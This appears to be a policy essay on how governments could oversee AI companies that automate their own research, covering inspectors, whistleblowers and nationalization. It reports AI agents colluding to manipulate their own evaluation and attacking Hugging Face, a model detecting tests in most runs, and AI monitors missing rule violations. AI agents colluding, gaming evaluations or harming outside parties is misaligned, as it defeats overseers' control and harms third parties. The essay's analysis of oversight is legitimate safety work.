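In late November 2026, the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, briefed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on AI research automation in a four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

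The directors combined the institute's own test results with figures from companies. The table draws on two accounts of the letter: *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026), from a German AI blog, and *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

| Finding in the letter | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| Agents do almost six workdays of work for each researcher's workday, up from half a day early in the year | OpenAI |
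| AI leads 26% of research and development | Anthropic |
| People read about 50 of the 100,000 agent transcripts that automated monitors flag | Anthropic |
| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, from Anthropic's internal data |
| The length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months, then in under five by February | The institute |
| GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was in a test in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise this | The institute |

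All the figures here on the speed of research came from the companies or from data they supplied. The institute had measured what finished models could do and how reliable tests of their behaviour were.

Its hacking figures are still valuable because no developer chose the tasks or the scoring. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five. But a faster rise in hacking ability, like a faster rise in benchmark scores, does not show whether automating AI research caused it.

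The 85% figure is a problem for government testing in general. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide some of its abilities. Another result in the letter, apparently also from the institute's tests, concerns using AI to do the checking instead. When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, which one might expect to help.

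Burnham also asked the companies directly. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes his calls on 28 November to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, by then the chair of Google DeepMind. He pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research and how concerned they were about its pace, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. The government did not publish their answers.

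Whatever Amodei and Hassabis told Burnham was a self-report, although a call from a prime minister can get a chief executive's attention quickly and makes it harder to claim later that nobody asked. Six days after the call, Anthropic refused by letter to send the Commons committee METR's unredacted assessment. In the same letter, White wrote that the company greatly valued its work with the institute. A company can easily hold both positions, since the institute mostly tests models and the committee was asking for records.

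Burnham published the directors' letter on 30 November and announced a cabinet committee on AI. The government also wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, under which developers would be open about risks and independent experts could check how developers manage them. Meanwhile, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The announcement did not include a legal right to see a model or a record.

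### Who gets to test first

Two months earlier, the institute had lost access to new models for reasons that had little to do with safety. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes an opposition leader questioning Burnham in Parliament about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico story that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them.

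A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, gives a more specific reason, which is that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. That is a reasonable aim if a model can find weaknesses in government networks. But Britain is a close ally with one of the most experienced testing bodies, and it had its own systems to protect.

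By 11 October the administration was again letting companies give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute published its tests of OpenAI's newest model on 1 December, so the lasting damage seems small.

The dispute still shows that the arrangement has little protection. A company can withdraw its consent, and a foreign government can persuade it to. If the official described the policy correctly, earlier British tests had also depended on the US government's approval, whether or not British officials knew. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but a company might then launch late in Britain or not at all. The condition also would not affect a model that the company used only for research in California.

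### Inspectors who stay

A resident inspector can watch the organisation that uses a model, whereas testers examine the model itself. At American nuclear plants, federal rules give the NRC's resident inspectors the same immediate access as employees. The operator must also keep its staff from announcing an inspector's arrival, so inspectors can see how people work on an ordinary day.

An inspector at an AI company could notice things that standard reports don't cover, such as help sessions emptying, as happened at OpenAI, or staff approving agents' work without reading it. METR's six people at Anthropic already have similar access, but at the company's invitation. An inspector would be there by law and would report to someone with the authority to act.

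Inspectors who work on site may still not understand what they see. The NRC's inspectors at Davis-Besse missed the acid leak for years. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades run from London, although the main supervisor of national banks had about 65 examiners based at the company. A Senate investigation found that the examiners had received reports showing the trading unit repeatedly breaking its risk limits and had not followed up. The bank had also left some of the unit's results out of its reports.

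Inspectors may also come to see things as the company does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim found a culture in which examiners deferred to banks and avoided disagreement with their superiors. One person told Beim's team of seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

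Supervisors have some defences against this. The NRC has rotated resident inspectors after at most seven years. A 2004 law stops a bank's lead examiners from taking a job there for a year after they leave the government. Inspectors at AI companies would need shorter rotations, because the research changes faster and the temptation to join the company is greater. The normal American civil service scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, and a leading AI researcher can earn many times that.

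Bank supervision offers a partial answer on pay. The main American bank supervisors do not have to follow the normal civil service scale, and the agency that oversees national banks is funded by fees from those banks. A levy on AI developers could work the same way, as long as they could not choose who received it. Before the financial crisis, an American lender could change supervisors by changing its charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Congress voted to abolish that office in 2010, after several of the largest institutions it oversaw had failed.

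An inspection team may not need to match the companies' salaries. An inspector needs to recognise when a company's account of its research does not fit the records, not to invent a better training method. A team could combine a few expensive specialists with auditors and people who have run large computing systems.

### The Institute for Progress's proposals

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed something close to resident inspection in 2026. Its plan would let CAISI place staff inside frontier developers to follow their main research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk. CAISI would also have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. The direct line would address one of the FAA's problems with the 737 MAX, where information reached one office and went no further.

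IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff and a minimum budget of $84 million a year, or about $457,000 per person. That has to cover salaries, computing and everything else, so CAISI could not hire many top researchers with it. IFP expects that a response to fully automated research would need much more.

The plan also lists figures that developers should publish, including the ratio of computing power spent on experiments designed by AI to that spent on experiments designed by people, how often people review or step in for each type of task, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. IFP argues that commercial sensitivity is a manageable problem because the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general technical facts. It thinks the public interest in information about an individual company's automation of its research outweighs the commercial harm.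 This directly challenges the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's assessment.

But IFP would limit legal mandates to information about managing risk, such as incident reports, and leave these figures on research speed to voluntary disclosure and pressure from employees. The government's main source on research speed would then be the staff placed inside the companies. IFP is reasonably concerned that developers could misuse a new regulatory apparatus, but a small set of compulsory figures would give the inspectors something to check.

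Another part of the plan could weaken the inspectors' independence. It would let CAISI sign contracts with developers, for example to subsidise computing power for their safety teams. CAISI would then be inspecting companies it was also paying, and a critical report might endanger a joint project. Separate offices could handle the inspections and the contracts.

A company would find it hard to expel inspectors who were there by law, but it could make them less useful. Managers could move sensitive discussions to meetings that inspectors don't attend, send inspectors more documents than they could read, or run the most advanced work at another site. Inspectors should therefore be able to choose which meetings they attend and which systems and sites they examine.

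### Monitoring computing power

Computing power is harder to hide than a conversation, because a large data centre needs a grid connection, cooling equipment and many thousands of chips from a few suppliers. Many developers also rent some or all of their capacity, so another company has records of how much they use. A government could ask that company for those records without going through the developer's management.

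President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters to the American government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the requirement ended because of an election, without any action by developers.

IFP proposes that the government track sales of American chips, build a data centre whose activity outsiders could verify, and have intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the owner's cooperation. The verification work is mainly meant to help countries check one another's compliance with an agreement. Within the United States, IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough.

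These methods are good at measuring how much computing power exists but much worse at showing what it is used for. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips running at full capacity and moves 25,000 of them from serving customers to running its own research agents. Its electricity use would hardly change. Even a detailed record of how the chips were working might reveal little, because an agent writing research code uses a chip in much the same way as an agent writing code for a customer.

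Training a large model is easier to recognise than the work of research agents, because thousands of chips have to exchange data for weeks. To detect research agents, a monitor would probably need to know which account ordered each job. The developer has that information, and sometimes the company renting out the chips does too. Google owns most of its own data centres, so there is often no outside company to ask, and other developers could leave fewer records with outside companies by building more of their own. Monitoring chip use also would not reveal better ideas, which can speed up progress without more chips.

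### What employees can report, and under which laws

Employees can explain what the numbers don't show, such as why a team changed its method or whether managers ignored a warning. A whistleblower gave the House committee Boeing's survey on undue pressure. But acceleration may not break any law, so employees also need protection when they report dangers that aren't illegal.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Position in December 2026 |
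|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents | Yes, but only a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk | In force since January |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a problem through work | Not directly, because the report must concern a breach of EU law | Has covered breaches of the AI Act since August |
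| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, including substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security | Introduced in May 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) | Workers in Britain | Yes, if someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger | In force since 1999 |

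SB 53 was an important step because it covers some dangers that break no law. It forbids contracts that stop protected employees from reporting, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach the company's directors. But the law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as a model escaping control. An employee who learned that research was going three times as fast would have to connect the speedup to such a risk.

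The definition of a protected employee is also narrow. An engineer who runs training systems may see the acceleration first but is not covered, because assessing risk is not that engineer's job. The protection also covers only reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, so an employee who sent METR's unredacted assessment to the House of Commons would not be protected.

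The EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive requires a report to concern a breach of law, but the AI Act obliges developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce serious risks, so someone who reasonably believes that a company has ignored a danger can often describe that as a breach. The directive can also protect people whose reports reveal trade secrets. However, it works through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher employed in San Francisco should not count on it. British whistleblower law is old, but it might still help researchers at Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

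The federal bill, which IFP supports, would close the largest gap by covering staff in any job across the United States, and dangers that break no law. Until it or a similar one passes, an American employee outside a safety team may get better protection from securities law. When someone's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. An employee who knew that a prospectus misled investors about the speed of research could use that route, but one who only thought the research was dangerous could not.

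### What staff have disclosed

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

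Anonymous accounts like these are weak evidence of what the models can do, because outsiders cannot see the test results or know how typical the sources are. The accounts are more useful as a guide to what to ask for. For example, a regulator that had read the story could request the records of those containment tests by name.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That might protect the public from misuse, but the companies could keep using the models for research while government testers lost their usual reason to see them. Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

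Some staff have spoken more openly. An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to learn how the models would behave unwatched. The institute's 85% figure is consistent with this. In September, a warning from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prompted questions to Burnham in the Commons. Public statements like these can put a subject on a government's agenda, but they consist mainly of judgements that other experts can dispute.

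Companies have several ways to discourage disclosure. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. Letting employees see only the projects they work on also reduces what any one person can report, though this is often justified because it protects the company from spies. Shares can discourage disclosure without any rule, because an employee about to become rich from a stock market listing has a strong reason to wait before speaking out.

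### Fewer people to notice

Automating AI research weakens this channel even if the law improves, because fewer people see each result. Suppose 50 people see the same worrying result, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it outside the company. The chance that at least one reports it is 92%. With ten people it falls to 40%, and with five to 23%. The real effect could be larger, because a company can trace a leak more easily in a small team, which gives each person more reason to keep quiet.

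A problem may also go unreported because no employee knows about it. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. At OpenAI in July, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. No OpenAI employee knew until Hugging Face reported the break-in, so whistleblower protection could not have helped earlier.

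Inspectors with a right to sample agents' logs could catch some of what employees no longer notice. However, they would need AI to search that much text, and Gioino reports that Chan described the AI tools investigators used on the Hugging Face agents' records as "super, super unreliable".

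## Would government ownership or joint control solve the problem?

Testers, inspectors and employees all carry evidence from a company to a separate authority. A more drastic approach is to stop keeping the two apart. If a government owned an AI developer, or shared control of it, the officials who could slow its research would also have a right to its records. The argument for doing this has three premises and a conclusion:

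1. Developers cannot reliably pass acceleration evidence to the government.
2. Developers will not slow down because of that evidence by themselves.
3. A late response could be catastrophic.
4. Therefore, one body should hold both the evidence and the authority to act on it.

### How well the premises hold up

Some evidence, such as a speed-up factor reported without supporting data, is hard to pass on reliably. But auditors can check the underlying records, and the main thing governments lack is a legal right to see them. Government ownership or joint control would not end the need to pass evidence along, because in any large organisation the people who notice a problem still have to tell the people who can act. Boeing and the FAA both failed to do this internally with MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX.

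Developers have little reason to slow down alone, but governments can have their own reasons to continue. In the earlier invented example, pausing alone lost the developer 10 and avoided 20 in harm, so a government that owned the developer and counted all of the harm would pause, for a net gain of 10. But if the rival were in another country and officials valued staying ahead of it at 15, pausing would leave the government 5 worse off, so it would continue too.

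If acceleration compounds, which experts dispute, a delay of a few months could matter a great deal. But the US government can act quickly without owning a company, as it did in June when it took two of Anthropic's models offline about a day after hearing of a problem. Having both evidence and authority also does not guarantee speed. The FAA had both when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. A takeover would also cause delays while officials and managers worked out who was in charge.

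### Ownership without access, and access without ownership

Even if all three premises were true, they would not show that the government needs to own anything. It needs a right to see the records, people who understand them, and the power to give orders. Inspectors at American nuclear plants have access to records without any ownership. Ownership doesn't guarantee access either. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but the deal gave it no board seat and no special right to information.

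The best argument for government ownership concerns decisions that the rules don't cover. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny compared public and private management of services such as prisons. A contract cannot cover everything, so a private operator can save money in ways the contract allows but that make the service worse, such as hiring less experienced guards. A public manager who does not keep the savings has less reason to do this. Similarly, an AI developer could follow every written rule on human review while its staff approved AI agents' work faster than they could read it.

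But a public manager also has less reason to improve the service. In the economists' model, public ownership works best where cost-cutting does serious damage and innovation matters little. AI research may meet the first condition, but it does not meet the second, because making AI safe will take a lot of innovation.

### What each form of control would transfer

| Form of control | Evidence the government gets | Decisions it gets | Precedent |
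|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | Everything the organisation records | All of them | The US government's monopoly on atomic energy, from 1946 |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | A right to all records, though the contractor's staff understand them best | Goals, budget and security, but not daily management | General Electric at the Hanford plutonium site |
| Temporary conservatorship | Full access to records and staff | All of them, until the government gives the company back | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
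| Special share | What the company discloses when it asks for consent | A veto over listed decisions | U.S. Steel, 2025 |
| Board seats or observers | What managers tell the board | Votes for directors, none for observers | Union Pacific Railroad, 1864 |
| Contract conditions | Whatever the contract specifies | The terms on which the government buys | Cost data from defence contractors, since 1962 |

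Full nationalization would need an act of Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, which he had done to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for what it takes. A leading AI developer is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, while Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, put the entire federal research budget at $200 billion. Their proposal would apply only if investors turned against the companies, which would presumably lower the price. One model they suggest is a public water or electricity utility, and they note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. But a loss of investor confidence is a poor trigger for dealing with acceleration, because investors would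 probably be slowest to abandon the company whose research was speeding up most.

In a contractor-run laboratory, the government could own the chips, the models and the records while a private company employed the researchers at private salaries. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) mentions that General Electric ran the Hanford site in Washington state on this basis. This avoids civil service pay limits but leaves the expertise with the contractor, so officials would still depend on the contractor's staff to explain the records.

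Conservatorship is the fastest way for a government to take full control of a company, provided the law is already in place. In September 2008 a federal agency took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which together owned or guaranteed nearly half of American mortgages, and replaced their chief executives. It used a law Congress had passed less than six weeks earlier. Two months before the takeover, their regulator had described both companies as adequately capitalised, so a government with the power to take over a company still needs good evidence about it. The government still controlled both companies in 2025, although the takeover had sounded temporary. For AI, conservatorship might suit an emergency, such as a developer losing control of its models, but it would be harder to decide when a gradual speed-up justified it.

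A golden share, which lets a government veto certain company decisions, works when those decisions are few, large and visible. The US government got one in U.S. Steel when it let a Japanese company buy the steelmaker, and can veto changes such as moving the headquarters. But AI research speeds up through thousands of small choices about which tasks to give to agents, and nobody takes those to the board. A useful veto would have to cover something measurable, such as devoting more than a set amount of computing power to research that AI directs.

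Directors learn mostly what managers choose to tell them. From 1864 the US president appointed five directors of the Union Pacific Railroad, which had received large public subsidies. Insiders still made the railroad overpay a construction company they owned, and a newspaper exposed the scheme in 1872. Directors also normally have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so a law that put officials on an AI company's board would have to let them report to a regulator.

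A government can use contracts to obtain evidence as well as products. Since 1962, companies negotiating large defence contracts without competition have had to certify that their cost data are accurate, and the government can recover money if the data are wrong. But this works only while the company wants the business. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* recounts an exchange from March 2026 in which someone asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would compel it to give the Defense Department a human-level AI. "No," she replied. "We control which models we deploy." Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. In March a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary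 injunction.

### The forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superhuman AI. He thought the government might work with the AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Lockheed Martin, instead of buying them, and that the leading researchers might move to a secure site. He argued for such a project because he thought start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that decisions about such a powerful technology should go through a government chain of command instead of a chief executive.

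The forecast still has time to come true. Officials have become much more involved since 2024, and intelligence agencies now use frontier models. But no government project has merged the companies' research teams, and Washington's strongest intervention so far concerned who could use finished models. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, concludes that formal seizure is unlikely without a crisis, but that "soft nationalization" is already under way. Under soft nationalization, the government gradually adds reporting duties, early access, security rules and control over releases until a private company operates much like a defence contractor.

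*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis of the June order, finds the government's authority plausible even though the facts were unclear. If the courts agree, officials can control access to a model without owning its developer. But they would not learn how fast research is moving inside the company by controlling releases.

The Cairo Review identifies several events that could push Washington towards a full takeover. One is a loss of visibility, such as officials learning too late about a major jump in capabilities. If so, secrecy about acceleration is risky for the companies too, and a developer that wants to avoid a takeover has a reason to show the government more than the law requires. It may not recognize this risk until a crisis has already changed officials' minds.

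Politicians as different as Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump have proposed public stakes in AI companies, as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted in June. Sanders wants to spread the wealth and increase public control, while Trump seems more interested in making deals. Either plan could give the government a reason to welcome acceleration. Suppose it owned 10% of a developer worth $500 billion. A restriction that cut the share price by a fifth would cost the public $10 billion on paper, and officials would have to explain the loss. The government would share some of the developer's incentive to avoid restrictions, and if its shares resembled the ones in Intel, they would not give it access to the developer's evidence that research was speeding up.

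### One project or several

A single national project would end the race between American companies, which is the strongest safety argument for it. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one will is about 14%, and merging them into one project with the same 5% risk would cut the total risk by almost two-thirds. The real gain would be smaller, because the companies use similar methods and might make the same mistake. The gain would disappear if facing less criticism raised the merged project's risk to 14%.

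Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, tentatively concludes that centralizing Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more government help securing them, but it would also be a more tempting target. Pooling computing power could give the United States a longer lead over China, and therefore more time to pause. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might respond by centralizing too. Forethought also warns that a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

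A single project would have no competitors with the technical knowledge to expose its mistakes. Amazon's researchers, for example, reported a weakness in Fable 5, and bank supervisors learned how unreliable internal risk models were partly by comparing different banks' estimates. With a single secret project, officials would have direct access to its data but no other project's data to compare it with.

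The project's staff might also become a weaker check on the people in charge. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an essay from a legal research institute, argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they can refuse illegal orders or report abuses. AI systems could do the same work without refusing or reporting anything. A president who controlled the most capable models and needed few people to run them would have much more power than one who had to persuade several companies to cooperate. Forethought sees this as a route to a coup and, at worst, permanent dictatorship.

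Supporters of a single project can reply that a chief executive with such a model would be even less accountable, since voters can remove a president. This argument is strong if one company is about to pull far ahead of everyone else, but weaker while several companies are close together, because each limits what the others can do. Forethought suggests two compromises. The central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with private companies. Or several companies could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. The approval system would give that body both evidence and authority without public ownership, because it could refuse permission until it had seen the records it needed.

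### Whether the state could run a developer

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that a government could run a frontier developer well. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises Cowen's argument from March that private companies built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software, so nationalization would hand the lead to competitors. After the June order, Cowen warned in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that even blocking access to a model could cripple AI progress. Cowen disclosed a seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, but the concern about government competence does not depend on it. That concern is a much stronger objection to running a developer than to inspecting one, because a state that could not build a good model might still be able to read computing-power records.

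Political interference is another risk. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that companies under state control would put more effort into pleasing politicians. The special share in U.S. Steel offers some support. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected. Protecting jobs may be a reasonable goal, but officials with the same power over an AI company might use it to bring forward the release of a popular product or keep a data centre open in an important state.

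The researchers might also leave, and a government that seized a developer's chips and models could not force them to keep working. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay written after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, jhallard points to tacit knowledge, which staff have never written down. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the formal authority to choose a chief executive, but the employees' knowledge gave them real authority over the decision.

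This obstacle will shrink if AI takes over more of the research. A developer whose agents did nearly all the work could keep operating after losing most of its staff, provided the new owner had the models, the chips and a few people who knew how to direct them. That would make nationalization easier, but also more dangerous because few people would be left to object.

A company can also become dependent on the government without anyone planning it. Willison (2026) reproduces an argument by Dean Ball that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up. Each week officials delay a release shortens that period. Repeated delays could weaken a company's finances until it needed public money, which would bring it closer to the takeover that Schneier and Sanders propose.

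### How other countries might respond

The Cairo Review argues that China needs nationalization less than Americans tend to assume. Beijing can already influence private developers through licences, public purchasing, access to computing power and Communist Party channels. The government also worries that a takeover would drive away the talented people who made its companies successful. China therefore shows that a state can have great authority over developers without owning them, though outsiders do not know how much Chinese officials learn about the speed of research.

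The United States and China may each misread what the other is doing. Chinese analysts already see Anthropic's ties to American intelligence agencies as evidence that its models are strategic weapons. An American takeover, even one meant to slow research down, could look to China like preparation to speed it up. The US government might try to reassure China by letting foreign inspectors in, but it would be unlikely to start with a secret national project.

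An international project would reduce this problem for the countries that joined. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how several governments might develop advanced AI together, though Forethought describes most of the series as unfinished work it does not plan to continue. The members would have less reason to race each other, but they would have to agree on who could order a pause.

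### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already given one agency both the evidence about a dangerous technology and the authority over it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies and told the AEC to keep making weapons, promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. The AEC had its own laboratories, test reactors and experts, and no one could build a nuclear plant without its permission. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by two historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work, describes how the AEC used this expertise and authority.

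In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a new type of reactor, called a fast breeder, on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts concluded that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, then told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the ground-breaking, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction.

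Congress learned of the experts' doubts only because another commissioner, Thomas Murray, mentioned them while asking for research money. By law, the AEC had to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". When the committee asked for the experts' report, the AEC offered it only if the committee kept it confidential, and the committee refused. The AEC also refused to give the report to Michigan's governor, because it was an internal document. Anthropic's dispute with the Commons committee is similar, except that the organisation withholding the evidence in 1956 was a public agency.

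That August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray against, on the condition that the company resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit in such circumstances but feared delaying an important programme. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

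The AEC also withheld a study of how bad a reactor accident could be. The AEC's 1957 estimate for a severe accident was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, which gave worse results because reactors had become larger. As Wellock recounts, the AEC hoped to offset this with proof that such accidents were extremely unlikely. But one contractor, working from limited data, could show only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of a reactor's operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could mean as many as two a year. Another method gave odds so low that the AEC's regulatory staff considered them useless.

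The AEC did not publish the update and refused requests for it from anti-nuclear groups and a US senator. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, calls this a cover-up. It says the update estimated up to 45,000 deaths and became public only in 1973, after a freedom of information request. Wellock writes that the update was not secret, since people knew it existed. The AEC had a scientific reason for caution, because a death toll means little without some idea of how likely the accident is. But it had published the 1957 study without a reliable probability, and critics of nuclear power had used that study against it ever since.

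The AEC's most serious lapse involved emergency cooling. By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that molten fuel might break through the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on getting water to the core quickly if the normal supply failed. In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had drained the model and never reached the core.

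The test showed that the AEC's methods of predicting how the cooling systems would behave were unreliable, but not that the systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in several ways. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld information from the Joint Committee. Utilities were pressing it for faster licences, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the fast breeder programme. The AEC had also moved money from safety research on existing reactors to that programme.

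The AEC's regulators were also overstretched. Between 1965 and 1970 their caseload grew by about 600% while their numbers grew by only 50%, leaving roughly a fifth as many staff for each case. Walker and Wellock also credit them with demanding high standards over the industry's protests. The AEC's leaders cared about safety, but they found it easier to assume that researchers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors.

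The AEC had no shareholders and did not profit from selling reactors. But it still had a developer's incentive, because the law required it to promote nuclear power, Congress pressed it to show results, and it feared losing what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. A government AI project created to stay ahead of China would have a similar incentive from the start.

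Military secrecy made the problem worse. In December 1949, staff at Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment, around 400 times the amount that later escaped from Three Mile Island. The public did not learn of it until 1986.

### What separate inspectors could repair

Congress eventually split the AEC into two agencies, separating promotion from regulation. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the agencies began work the following January. The NRC took over regulation, and the other agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. Critics had long complained that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but Nixon proposed a new agency because he wanted to license reactors faster during the energy crisis.

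The Joint Committee's staff had considered separating regulation from the AEC after the 1956 dispute but advised against it, mainly because a separate regulator would struggle to recruit qualified people. The AEC went on assessing itself for almost 20 more years. Governments face the same shortage of qualified people in AI, so they may be tempted to let a national project assess itself until there are enough experts for a separate inspectorate.

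A smaller reform came much sooner. In 1957 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts a permanent legal role, made the panel's reports on licences public and required hearings on every reactor application. The commission disliked these changes but accepted them because they were part of a bill it badly wanted, which insured reactor owners. The reform made the experts' doubts public without changing who owned or regulated reactors. A law funding an AI project could similarly require an outside panel to review the project's speed and publish its conclusions, with the technical details removed.

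Separation did not solve everything. Four years after the NRC opened, the Three Mile Island accident showed that the agency had failed to learn from similar malfunctions at other plants. A separate regulator can also lose its independence. In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Stein describes how the White House dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025 and an official then reportedly said the agency should "rubberstamp" reactor designs the Department of Energy had already approved. The NRC would then be deferring to the department that inherited the AEC's promotional work. Stein points out that presidents and Congress have always influenced the NRC, and considers it more important to protect its technical staff and the panel of experts, which still publishes its advice.

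Government-owned sites need outside inspection too. The NRC does not regulate most of the nuclear weapons complex, so in 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to examine it. The board has its own experts and keeps inspectors at several sites. It cannot give orders, but the energy secretary must answer its recommendations publicly. A similar board would be a good minimum for a government AI laboratory, but inspectors there would also need the power to briefly stop research they found accelerating dangerously while others reviewed the evidence.

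### What legislators could repair

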